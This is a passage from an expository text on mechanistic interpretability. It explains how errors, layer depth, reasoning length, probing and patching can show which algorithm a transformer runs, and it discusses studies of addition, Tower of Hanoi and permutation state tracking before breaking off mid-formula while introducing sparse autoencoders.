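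Different algorithms can also make the same mistakes. Close-carry errors fit the noisy estimate that Wen and colleagues propose, but they would also fit a model that uses only the next column to the right to determine the carry, and carries at random when that column adds up to 9. Carefully chosen sums can distinguish the two. In both 241 + 250 and 244 + 254, the tens column adds up to 9 and the correct hundreds digit is 4. A model that bases the carry on the tens column alone should wrongly write 5 equally often for both sums. A noisy estimate, with the same noise as before, should give an error rate of about 4 per cent for the first sum, where Φ is 0.91, and about 34 per cent for the second, where Φ is 0.98.

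Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that predict different wrong answers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a test on 347 + 231 = 578, in which the researchers replace the activations of the circuit for the units digit with those from 347 + 415 = 762. The last digit should become 2. If the circuit also handles the carry, the model should write 582, and if another part of the network handles it, the model should write 572.

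An explanation can help researchers find the inputs most likely to refute it. If the three circles in Zhong's pizza network count equally, the correct answer's total score is 3 when the two inputs are the same. The score falls to its lowest values, about 0.9, when the inputs differ by 26 or 29 (equivalently, 33 or 30 the other way round the circle). Under the clock explanation, these pairs should be no harder than others. A researcher could therefore add noise to the network's activations and check whether it gets these pairs wrong first.

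Some mistakes may arise outside the circuit that the explanation describes. In a network that does addition, the tokeniser can introduce an error before the addition begins, or a later layer can turn the circuit's correct output into a wrong answer. To locate the fault, a researcher can check whether the circuit's intermediate values were right on the failed problem, then patch in correct values and see whether the answer becomes correct. If the carry was already correct, the mistake is not evidence against an explanation of how the network computes carries. But someone defending the explanation could also excuse almost any failed prediction by blaming another part of the network.

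That excuse is harder to use if the researcher writes down, before running the test, which inputs should fail, what the wrong answers should be and how she will recognise a fault outside the circuit. For the pizza network, she would expect pairs that differ by 26 or 29 to fail first. Pairs that differ by 4 should be among the last to fail, because all three circles give them a strong signal. If they failed first, she would have to count that against her explanation.

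## Can the difficulty of a problem show which algorithm a network runs?

A forward pass has no equivalent of the reaction times Sternberg used to study how people search their memory, because a model with 32 layers runs all 32 however hard the problem is. Inputs with more tokens take longer, but that is true whichever algorithm the model runs.

### Substitutes for reaction time

Researchers have four main substitutes, and each needs an assumption to connect it with the steps of an algorithm:

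| Measure of cost | What has to be true if it is to count steps |
|---|---|
| The layer at which the answer becomes readable | The answer becomes readable soon after the network computes it, and all layers do similar amounts of work |
| The number of layers a network needs to learn the task | Networks with different numbers of layers learn the same algorithm |
| Accuracy as problems get longer | Errors build up with the number of steps in a known way |
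| The number of tokens a model writes before it answers | The model writes about the same amount for each step, and uses what it writes |

Researchers often use the logit lens to find the layer at which an answer becomes readable. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and after the last layer the network converts the total into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this conversion to the total after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. If the right digit is the most probable token from layer 20 for some sums and only from layer 26 for others, the second group seems to have needed more computation.

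An answer can also become readable and then disappear. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, asked models to work out family relations. On the longest chains of relations, the right answer was Phi-4-Reasoning's top token in up to 50 per cent of cases at intermediate layers, but in only 10 per cent at the last layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that training had tuned the model to a different format.

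Layer counts may not be comparable between models either. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared two Qwen 2.5 models with 28 and 48 layers by predicting the activations of one from those of the other. The predictions worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 in the smaller model and layer 24 in the larger. The larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers, so a six-layer delay doesn't represent the same amount of computation in both.

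The reason a problem is hard also matters. A hundred separate sums take a lot of work but can all be done at once, whereas in a chain of a hundred sums, each needs the result of the one before. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) separates depth, the length of such a chain, from the total amount of work in tasks that AI agents carry out in a command-line terminal. With the amount of work held constant, deeper tasks had lower pass rates (a rank correlation of −0.31 over 105 tasks). Only tasks that were both deep and laborious were harder than the rest.

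### Algorithms that don't fit into one forward pass

Some algorithms need more steps in a row than a network has layers. A layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so if every step takes at least one layer, a network can't run such an algorithm in a single forward pass.

In 3,567 + 1,438 = 5,005, the units add up to 15 and produce a carry. The tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so each column produces a carry only if it receives one. Column addition works out these carries one after another. With 100-digit numbers, the chain of carries can be almost 100 columns long, and a model that writes its answer from the left needs the final carry before it can write the first digit. A model with 32 layers can't work through that many columns in one pass if each column takes a layer.

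The network could combine columns in pairs instead. Every column produces a carry, blocks one or passes one on, and so does every pair of neighbouring columns. A pair does what its left column does, unless that column passes carries on, in which case the pair does what its right column does. The network can combine all the pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so 100 columns take 7 rounds, because 2⁷ is 128, and doubling the length adds one more.

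Addition also has a shortcut that takes a fixed number of layers. Whether a column receives a carry depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, the column receives a carry. An attention layer could in principle look up that nearest column directly. So the depth limit rules out one explanation of how a 32-layer model adds long numbers, but leaves at least two others.

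Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Two examples are tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements and graph connectivity, which asks whether a route leads from one point to another through a web of links. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) explains that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either problem at every length, unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a related conjecture about parallel computers, where all known methods for graph connectivity seem to need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the graph's size.

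Merrill and Sabharwal prove that logarithmic growth in depth is enough for a transformer. Their method for tasks like the rearrangements handles n tokens with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This gives 29 layers for 64 tokens and 33 for 65, so 32 layers are enough for up to 64 tokens. The paper's introduction gives 107 tokens, which is the result without rounding up. The formula gives a sufficient depth, and a network might need fewer layers. The impossibility result concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't prove that a 32-layer model must fail at 200 tokens.

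Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the rearrangements. They recorded how far into a sequence the best network of each depth could get with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The results fit

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

which gives about 55 tokens for 12 layers and 313 for 24. A network that follows 313 rearrangements with 24 layers can't be carrying them out one at a time, unless a single layer can do a dozen in a row. This is good evidence against a step-by-step explanation. It doesn't single out an alternative, because several algorithms share the logarithmic growth.

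A network won't necessarily learn an algorithm just because it has enough layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for connectivity handles 128 points with 32 layers, but it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, which is more than two million in this case. According to the title of *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), transformers also need the right data to learn such solutions.

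### Do harder problems use more layers?

A network that builds one result on another should use more of its layers for longer chains of reasoning, and should do the later steps in later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for both patterns in pretrained language models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of a text and measured how much this changed what later layers did on the rest of it. If e_l is the effect of skipping layer l, the depth score is

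d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

If only layers 10, 20 and 30 mattered, with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score would be (30 + 40 + 30) / 6 = 16.7. Larger effects in later layers would raise it. But the score was no higher for the harder problems in MATH, a set of math problems graded by difficulty, or for questions in MQuAKE that link more facts. With only 20 examples per level, the test could have missed a small increase.

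In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's activations after a given layer with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the network the model still needed them. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network. It did not need the numbers for the later steps for more layers than the others.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, got a similar result with Qwen 2.5 models. One of their measures is the layer where the logit lens's prediction has moved most of the way to the final one. In a model with 64 layers, this was layer 60 for everyday language understanding, 57 for grade-school mathematics and 59 for contest mathematics. Models trained to write long chains of thought had no greater effective depth than the models they were trained from. But Hu and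 colleagues acknowledge that the measure is unstable. In a small model with 28 layers, it gave layers 20, 1 and 24 for the same three tasks.

Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu's team missed a real effect by defining difficulty loosely and averaging over many tokens. They tested models on stories of the form "Ann has a son called Bob. Bob has a sister named Carol", with two to ten relations to combine and a one-token answer. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did badly at every length.

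The effect was clearest in GPT-2 and Pythia models after Curth and colleagues retrained all their weights on the task. When they adjusted only the attention layers, using a more limited method, the answer became readable at similar layers for every length. Csordás and colleagues also found that networks trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps, whereas a Llama model that they only fine-tuned mostly did not. Whether the depth a network uses reflects a problem's difficulty therefore seems to depend on how the network was trained.

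If a model reaches its answer at the same layer for two relations and for ten, it probably doesn't work through them one by one after reading the story. But this flat result is also hard to interpret because the model may have combined some of the relations while reading. Curth and colleagues patched activations and found that their retrained models did this, passing information about early relations on to later words before the question appeared. Counting layers at the last word then measures only part of the computation.

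*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effective dimension of a model's activations as it writes a solution does track the problem's difficulty. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it distinguished the easiest MATH problems from the hardest with a score of 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contain signs of difficulty, but the number of directions doesn't show how many steps the model takes, because hard problems might involve a wider range of ideas.

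### The length of the reasoning

A model that writes a chain of thought makes another forward pass for each token, so its number of layers no longer limits the number of steps it can take. But Merrill and Sabharwal explain that the number of tokens has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's length before a transformer can solve problems such as connectivity for inputs of every length.

The number of tokens in a response may not work like a reaction time. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight variants of reasoning models on three mathematics contests and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by length and correlated length with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was −0.59, meaning that longer responses tended to be less accurate. The correlation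 was positive in only 3 of the 32 combinations of model and test, all from one model set to low reasoning effort.

Length is therefore a poor sign of a good answer, but it may still be a reasonable measure of how much computation a problem takes. People also make more mistakes on the problems that take them longest. If the groups mixed easy and hard questions, the correlation could be negative even if every step took the same number of tokens. A more basic weakness of using length as a measure is that a model can repeat itself, check a result three times or do several steps within one token.

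Chen and colleagues propose counting only tokens whose predictions settle late. For each token, they use the logit lens to find the first layer at which the predicted probabilities come close to the final ones. They call the token a deep-thinking token if that layer is in about the last 15 per cent. In one example, predictions of words such as "and" often settled early, while predictions of results after an equals sign settled late. The prediction of the answer 13 settled earlier when the model repeated it.

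This measure looks more like a reaction time than total length does, because it is low where the model only has to copy. It also suggests that an average over a whole answer could hide an effect, since the answer may contain many words like "and". The share of deep-thinking tokens correlated with accuracy at 0.69 on average, but Chen and colleagues again computed each correlation from only five groups, which tends to exaggerate it.

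### A formula for accuracy and length

Accuracy usually falls as problems get longer, and the shape of the fall may show how errors arise. If a model gets every step right with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, it solves a problem of c steps with probability pᶜ. Doubling the length then squares the accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that this rule fits poorly. They derive a different one from four assumptions:

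- For a given task and prompt, the model behaves like a small transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never makes mistakes.
- The model writes a wrong token when the difference between its final activations and the ideal ones, measured as the length of a vector, exceeds a threshold τ.
- The largest such error in an answer has q components, which vary from problem to problem according to a normal distribution around zero.
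- The variance of each component is σ²c^(2α), so it grows with the length c of the problem.

The idea behind the last assumption is that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and longer problems contain more of them. If the resulting small errors are independent, they partly cancel out and α is 1/2. If they all push in the same direction, α is 1, which is the value Raju and Netrapalli choose. With r = qσ²/τ², the accuracy is

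a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula is much simpler when q is 2 and α is 1:

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The parameter r works as a noise rate. The average squared error is rc² times the squared threshold, so the two are equal when c is 1/√r. If r is 0.0001, that length is 100. The table compares this case with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100:

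| Length | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raju and Netrapalli's formula | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Independent errors | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Under this formula, accuracy stays close to 1 for longer and then drops more steeply. For long problems, it falls as c^(−αq), or c^(−q) when α is 1. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, but the derivation in its appendix leads to −αq. With α = 1 and q = 2, doubling an already long problem should therefore divide its accuracy by about 4, rather than by the 16 that the main text's exponent implies.

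Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- multiplying and adding small numbers in a long chain
- choosing the items in a list with the largest sum when no two may be neighbours
- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed method
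- binary addition
- multiplication by 7,869

The formula fitted nearly all 24 combinations of task and model well, with some systematic deviations. For example, it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different algorithms for different lengths, so no single small transformer could stand in for it. They then wrote a prompt that prescribed a method without using the word "addition". Pro had to write both numbers as lists of digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, handle the carries, reverse the result and join it into a number. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

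The recovery supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it. The prescribed method also makes the model line up the digits explicitly, and Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes on long sums were mostly misalignments. So a model that always used the same algorithm but sometimes misaligned the numbers might also have recovered.

Even a perfect fit would not identify a circuit, because the same formula fits both list reversal and multiplication, which require different algorithms. The small transformer in the derivation is also a stand-in for the full model. Raju and Netrapalli define it by the full model's answers and do not look for it in the activations.

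The fit doesn't even settle how the errors build up. Averaged over all tasks and models, α = 1/2 fits as well as α = 1, partly because c^(−αq) stays the same if α is halved and q doubled. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives values of q that could be the number of directions in which the model is likely to go wrong. But for the chain of small calculations, q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Pro. For Pro's addition by the prescribed method, q was 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of directions.

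If models make mistakes because they attend to irrelevant digits, labelling each digit with its place should reduce those mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials, in which the power of x marks each digit's place, before multiplying them. The length 1/√r rose from about 7 digits to about 16, and Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt. This fits the attention explanation, but the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication.

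### Did reasoning collapse?

Shojaee and colleagues had interpreted a steep fall in accuracy differently. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they compared reasoning models, which produce chains of thought, with models that don't, using puzzles whose complexity they could adjust. The models without chains of thought did as well or better on simple puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately complex ones. Beyond some level of complexity, the accuracy of both fell to zero. They concluded that reasoning models collapse at a higher complexity but have the same fundamental limitations.

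One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. With r = 0.0001 and q = 2 as before, Raju and Netrapalli's formula gives:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
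|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A model with the same noise rate throughout would thus seem to lose its ability somewhere between six disks and nine.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the claim by giving the models a rule for working out each move from the move's number in binary, then asking for the first c moves with ten disks. The models no longer had to find a solution, but their accuracy still collapsed as c grew, in line with the formula. A collapse alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can't work out what to do. The failures Shojaee and colleagues observed may still have had another cause, because a model that has to find the moves itself can go wrong in more ways.

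*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the failures to the experimental design. It cites a replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Automatic marking would count this as a failure to solve the puzzle.

These three explanations could all produce the same accuracy curve, but the wrong answers could help to decide between them. A model that stops early should leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. If accumulated noise causes the failures, the list should usually begin with a long run of correct moves before the first mistake. A model without a workable method should make mistakes early, even when the puzzle is short enough for it to write out the whole solution.

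## How do the three kinds of evidence work together on one task?

A probe, an accuracy curve or a list of wrong answers is usually consistent with several explanations when it is the only evidence. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses all three kinds of evidence on one task, which resembles following shuffled cups on a table. A language model reads a series of rearrangements and gives the order of the objects after each one. The paper describes four algorithms that a network might use, predicts the probing and patching results for each, and compares these predictions with results from trained networks.

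### Rearranging three objects

Three objects can stand in six orders, and there are six ways to rearrange them, which mathematicians call permutations. One leaves the row alone, three swap two objects, and two are rotations, which move the last object to the front or the first to the end. Here is a series of three permutations, starting from ABC:

1. Swap the last two objects, which gives ACB.
2. Move the last object to the front, which gives BAC.
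3. Swap the first two objects, which gives ABC.

Li and colleagues call the order after each step a state, so the states here are ACB, BAC and ABC.

We can also combine two permutations into one, which is called composition, without knowing which row they apply to. Steps 1 and 2 together have the same effect on any row as swapping the first two objects. The order of the steps matters, because doing step 2 before step 1 swaps the outer two instead. But the grouping doesn't matter. Combining steps 2 and 3 first gives a swap of the last two objects, and doing that after step 1 returns the row to ABC, as before.

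A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. A rotation takes two swaps, so it is even. To find the parity of a state, we only have to count the odd permutations that led to it. The series above contains two, so its final state is even, which leaves ABC, BCA and CAB as possibilities. Knowing the parity cuts the options from 6 to 3, or from 120 to 60 if there are five objects.

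### Four ways to do it

Suppose the series has eight permutations. The sequential algorithm computes each state from the one before. If each step takes one layer, state 8 is ready after layer 8.

The parallel algorithm avoids the chain of steps, but it works only for three objects. It treats each permutation as a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, sometimes followed by a swap of the first two objects. For example, we can swap the last two objects by moving the last one to the front and then swapping the first two. Each swap reverses the direction of the rotations that come after it. A network can therefore count the swaps and add up the rotations, subtracting each rotation that follows an odd number of swaps. In the series above, the rotations are 1, 1 and 0, and the first and third steps include a swap. The rotations add up to 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 and the two swaps cancel out, so the row returns to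 its original order. The network can compute both totals in a fixed number of layers, however long the series is.

The associative algorithm composes neighbouring permutations before it has the state they apply to. In layer 1, each position combines its own permutation with the previous one. Layer 2 combines these pairs into blocks of four, and layer 3 combines those into blocks of eight. The eighth position covers steps 7 and 8 after layer 1, steps 5 to 8 after layer 2, and steps 1 to 8 after layer 3. The state at a position is ready once its block reaches back to the first step.

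The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of every state in a few layers, by counting odd permutations. It then uses the same doubling to compute the parity complement, Li and colleagues' term for the other information needed to identify the state. With three objects, the complement specifies which of the three orders with that parity is the correct one.

### Deriving the signatures

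A linear probe at each position should be able to read a state once the network has computed it. In a series of length T, the share of states computed after layer l should be l/T for the sequential algorithm and 2ˡ/T for the associative one. Before a state is computed, the probe's accuracy on random permutations should be one in six, or one in three if the activations already contain the parity.

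Li and colleagues' main patching test, prefix patching, uses an original series and an altered one that differ only in their first permutation and end in different states. The researcher runs the network on the altered series and, after a chosen layer, overwrites the activations at positions 1 to t with those from the original. This should restore the original answer only if those positions include the one from which later layers read information about the first permutation. Under the sequential algorithm, that information moves along one position per layer. Under the associative algorithm, it is in position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2, and position 8 after layer 3.

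For eight permutations, the signatures are:

| Algorithm | States ready after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Parity becomes readable | Positions to restore after layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1/8, 2/8, 3/8 | with the state, or never | 1, 2, 3 |
| Parallel | all at once, after a fixed number of layers | by that same layer | 1 before that layer, 8 after it |
| Associative | 2/8, 4/8, 8/8 | with the state, or never | 2, 4, 8 |
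| Parity-associative | 2/8, 4/8, 8/8 | for all states, in early layers | 2, 4, 8 if the final parities match, otherwise all 8 once parity is computed |

(The first state is simply the result of the first permutation, so a sequential network could have it before layer 1 and stay one state ahead of the table. Its progress would still be linear. "Never" is possible in the parity column because activations can identify a state without storing its parity in a form that a linear probe can read.)

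The prediction in the last cell follows from which position contains the parity. If the two series end in states of different parity, the final position of the altered run already contains the wrong parity after the early layers. Restoring positions 1 to 4 after layer 2 then brings back the complement but not the parity, so the network should answer with an order of the wrong parity. Averaging over all pairs of series would make this result harder to see, so the pairs need to be sorted by whether their final states have the same parity.

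Deriving signatures first also helps prevent researchers from misreading the probe results. Three of the four algorithms would make probe accuracy rise from layer to layer, and only the shape of the rise distinguishes the sequential algorithm from the other two. A researcher who saw the curve before working this out could easily have taken the rise as evidence of step-by-step reasoning and reported the wrong algorithm.

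But a paper can present the signatures before the results even if the researchers derived them afterward. Li and colleagues took three of the algorithms from earlier work, but knew of no previous proposal for the parity-associative one, which they introduce as useful for understanding real models. They probably thought of it after seeing some results. If so, the measurement that suggested it can't count as a test of it, though their other measurements still can.

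### From four algorithms to two

The main experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues generated a million series of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five. They used 90 per cent of the series to train the models to give the state after every permutation, and kept the rest for analysis. The trained models were almost perfectly accurate on series up to roughly the length of those used in training, so their correct answers did not help distinguish between the algorithms.

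The depth limit was more informative. A network with 12 layers can't process 100 permutations at one per layer, so we can rule out the simplest sequential explanation without examining any activations. The network could still do eight or nine steps in each layer, and the limit is not evidence against the parallel algorithm.

Probe results count against both the sequential and the parallel algorithm. The share of states that probes could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, but in a sequential network it would grow linearly, even with several steps per layer. The parallel algorithm predicts that short and long series become readable at the same layer. When Li and colleagues trained separate probes for lengths from 5 to 100, longer series became readable at later layers, and the longest readable length again grew roughly exponentially with depth. This is relative-complexity evidence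 like Sternberg's, but measured in layers instead of milliseconds.

Patching showed that the networks used these intermediate results. The prefix the researchers had to restore grew exponentially with depth, for both three and five objects. The researchers also set activations to zero at one position at a time, which tests another consequence of the doubling. To get the eighth state, the associative algorithm needs only positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 after layer 1, and only 4 and 8 after layer 2. In the trained networks, zeroing any position in the early layers did a lot of damage, while in later layers the positions that mattered were further apart.

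Theory alone could not have established the result for five objects, because the impossibility proof for that version does not rule out a shortcut that works up to 100.

### Associative or parity-associative?

The remaining two algorithms make the same prediction about how many states are ready, so neither depth nor the state probes could tell them apart on that basis, but the parity probes could. In some networks, they read the parity of the state from early layers. At around layer 2, the state probe for three objects gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as we would expect if the activations contained no information about the order except its parity. In other networks, the parity probes could read parity only at the last layer or not at all.

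A network might not use the parity that a probe can read from it, so Li and colleagues sorted their patching tests by parity. In the networks where parity was readable early, pairs of series that ended in the same parity gave the associative pattern. For pairs with opposite parities, restoring part of the series after the early layers pushed the network towards orders of the wrong parity. In the other networks, both groups of pairs gave the associative pattern. Every network that probing classified as associative or parity-associative got the same classification from patching.

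The signatures were also stable within a network. The patching results varied little across 200 pairs of series, and the accuracies of ten probes trained on different subsets of the data had standard deviations below 0.001.

The networks' errors gave a separate check. Li and colleagues tested the networks on series of different lengths, some longer than 100, and found the lengths at which parity accuracy and state accuracy dropped below 98 per cent. In associative networks, both dropped at the same length. Parity-associative networks still got the parity right on series that were too long for them to get the state right. Luck explains little of that gap. If a network with three objects picks a wrong order at random, the order has the right parity two times in five, so parity accuracy would fall slightly later than state accuracy in any network. But both curves fell so steeply that this would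 hardly separate the two lengths.

The mistakes on long sequences came from ordinary runs rather than patched ones, and they also showed a split between parity and the rest of the state. But errors alone could not have shown how the network computed the rest of the state, because a network that computed parity all at once and then tracked the rest step by step could fail in the same way.

Attention maps suggest where the parity comes from. In the early layers of parity-associative networks, Li and colleagues found attention heads (units that gather information from other positions) that concentrated on odd permutations. They scored each head by the share of series lengths at which it gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones:

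| Objects | Highest score in a parity-associative network | Highest score in an associative network |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 90.1% | 3.3% |
| Five | 83.6% | 5.9% |

Counting odd permutations should produce this pattern, and the gap is large. The maps of associative networks are weaker evidence. Attention in these networks formed a rough tree with wider spacing in later layers, but the tree had redundant and crossing branches even after the researchers kept only the strongest connections leading to the final position. They suspect that several trees overlap, because the network has to produce all 100 states, not just the last.

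### The same training, a different algorithm

Li and colleagues trained some models that differed only in the order of their training data. Some learned the associative algorithm and others the parity-associative one. An explanation that is right about one model may therefore be wrong about another trained on the same data, even though both give the same answers on series of ordinary length.

They then trained different models, with up to 12 orderings of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on ordinary text. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the parity-associative one. Model size made little difference.

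For these comparisons, the researchers classified each model after 10,000 training steps by how accurately it predicted parity and state at different lengths, instead of repeating every test on every model. They justified this shortcut with the training curves. Parity-associative networks first learned parity over the whole series and only later learned the states, while associative networks improved on both together. The shortcut is reasonable, but it makes the proportions depend on error evidence alone.

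Training on a different task first could determine which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity became parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to be associative. Models that started from random weights and first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, whose symbols clustered into topics, always became associative. Training first on documents of random symbols, as a control, did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. The parity result also gives some support to the classification, because the error test labelled models as parity-associative after the researchers had deliberately taught them parity.

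Associative networks usually learned faster and handled long series better than parity-associative ones. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gradually lengthened the training series for five GPT-2 models, and all five were perfect on series of up to 25. At that stage, the two that turned out to be associative could also handle series of length 50, but the three parity-associative ones could not.

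### Gaps in the explanation

Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient, and they considered only a few candidates. A network could, for example, combine permutations in threes and cover a series of 100 in five layers, which would also give exponential growth but at a different rate. A network may also mix block sizes or use several overlapping trees, and "roughly exponential" curves don't distinguish these possibilities very well. The tests support a family of associative methods more firmly than the exact procedure in the table.

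The parity-associative explanation also contains a step that nobody has specified. Its outline combines the complements of two blocks with an operation called "comp", and Li and colleagues deliberately leave open how that operation works. Suppose that the complement is the rotation, as in the parallel algorithm, and that two blocks each rotate the row by one place. The total rotation is 1 + 1 = 2 if the first block is even and 1 − 1 = 0 if it is odd. The two complements are the same in both cases, so "comp" needs parity as well, but the outline gives it only the complements.

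The activations don't identify the operation either. With three objects, the states formed a triangular prism. Parity ran along its length, and each of the three long edges paired an even order with an odd one, but which orders were paired varied from network to network. With five objects, three directions were not enough to separate the states, and the four visible clusters depended on the position of one particular object. Li and colleagues think the operation may be brittle and may rely partly on memorisation. That would explain why the parity survives on longer series when the state doesn't, but this is a guess until someone finds the operation.

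*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found a related split between training runs of small transformers that had to track five objects without writing intermediate text. Some runs ended near an accuracy of 1/120, the rate from guessing, and others near 1/60, because they had learned parity and guessed the rest. This supports the idea that transformers learn parity separately, but it is not evidence for or against the doubling.

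The split appeared only when training supplied the state after every permutation. Networks trained on just the final answer stayed within 0.0012 of the guessing baseline on average. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) moved the task into Python code that shuffles variables, and transformers again needed frequent information about the states to learn it. Li and colleagues' models had a correct state to learn from at all 100 positions. Ordinary text rarely contains anything like that, so language models trained on it may never develop the same algorithms.

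Li and colleagues tried a version in ordinary language, with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3". A pretrained Pythia model looked parity-associative and one that started from random weights looked associative, the reverse of the tendency in the main experiments. The reversal may be chance, because there was only one model of each kind and the algorithm a model learns varies so much between runs. These models had also been trained on the task.

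Belinda Li's conclusion that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan", in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*, is too general. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, without training them on the task. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and then asked what was in one box. At the last word of the prompt, probes identified the box holding each mentioned object with less than 30 per cent accuracy, against about 12 per cent for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box the prompt asked about reached nearly 90 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing.

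Either associative algorithm would have put the complete arrangement at the last position, but CodeLlama seems to have collected the relevant objects only once it reached the question. Tang and colleagues also found that the box's earlier contents did not become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. This is evidence against a sequential method but not against a tree, because the last position in a tree holds the combined effect of the latest steps and never the earlier states.

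They suspect that their results differ from Li's because their own prompts name each object as it moves. A model can then find many of the answers by looking for mentions of the right box, whereas an instruction like "swap positions 2 and 3" doesn't name the objects that move. The two studies also used different models and training, so a direct test would have to give the same model both kinds of instruction.

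## How far do these tests reach in large language models?

The networks that tracked rearrangements had been trained on a single task, and researchers could compare them with four candidate algorithms. A commercial language model does thousands of tasks with the same weights, and for most of them nobody has a list of candidates. Researchers therefore try to get hypotheses from the network itself. Many methods build a second, more readable model of the network. Researchers then have to show that this model works in the same way as the network.

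### From neurons to features

Single neurons are a poor place to look for intermediate values in a large model because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts can't each have their own neuron.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

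- P: (1, 0)
- Q: (−0.5, 0.87)
- R: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, we multiply the two activations by the two numbers in its direction, add the products and count a negative total as 0. If only P is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings for P, Q and R are 1, 0 and 0. If P and Q are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. We can still tell which concepts are present, although each looks half as strong. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. So superposition works well only if few concepts are present at once. This is plausibly true of language, since a sentence about Dallas has nothing to do with most of the concepts a model can represent.

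A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

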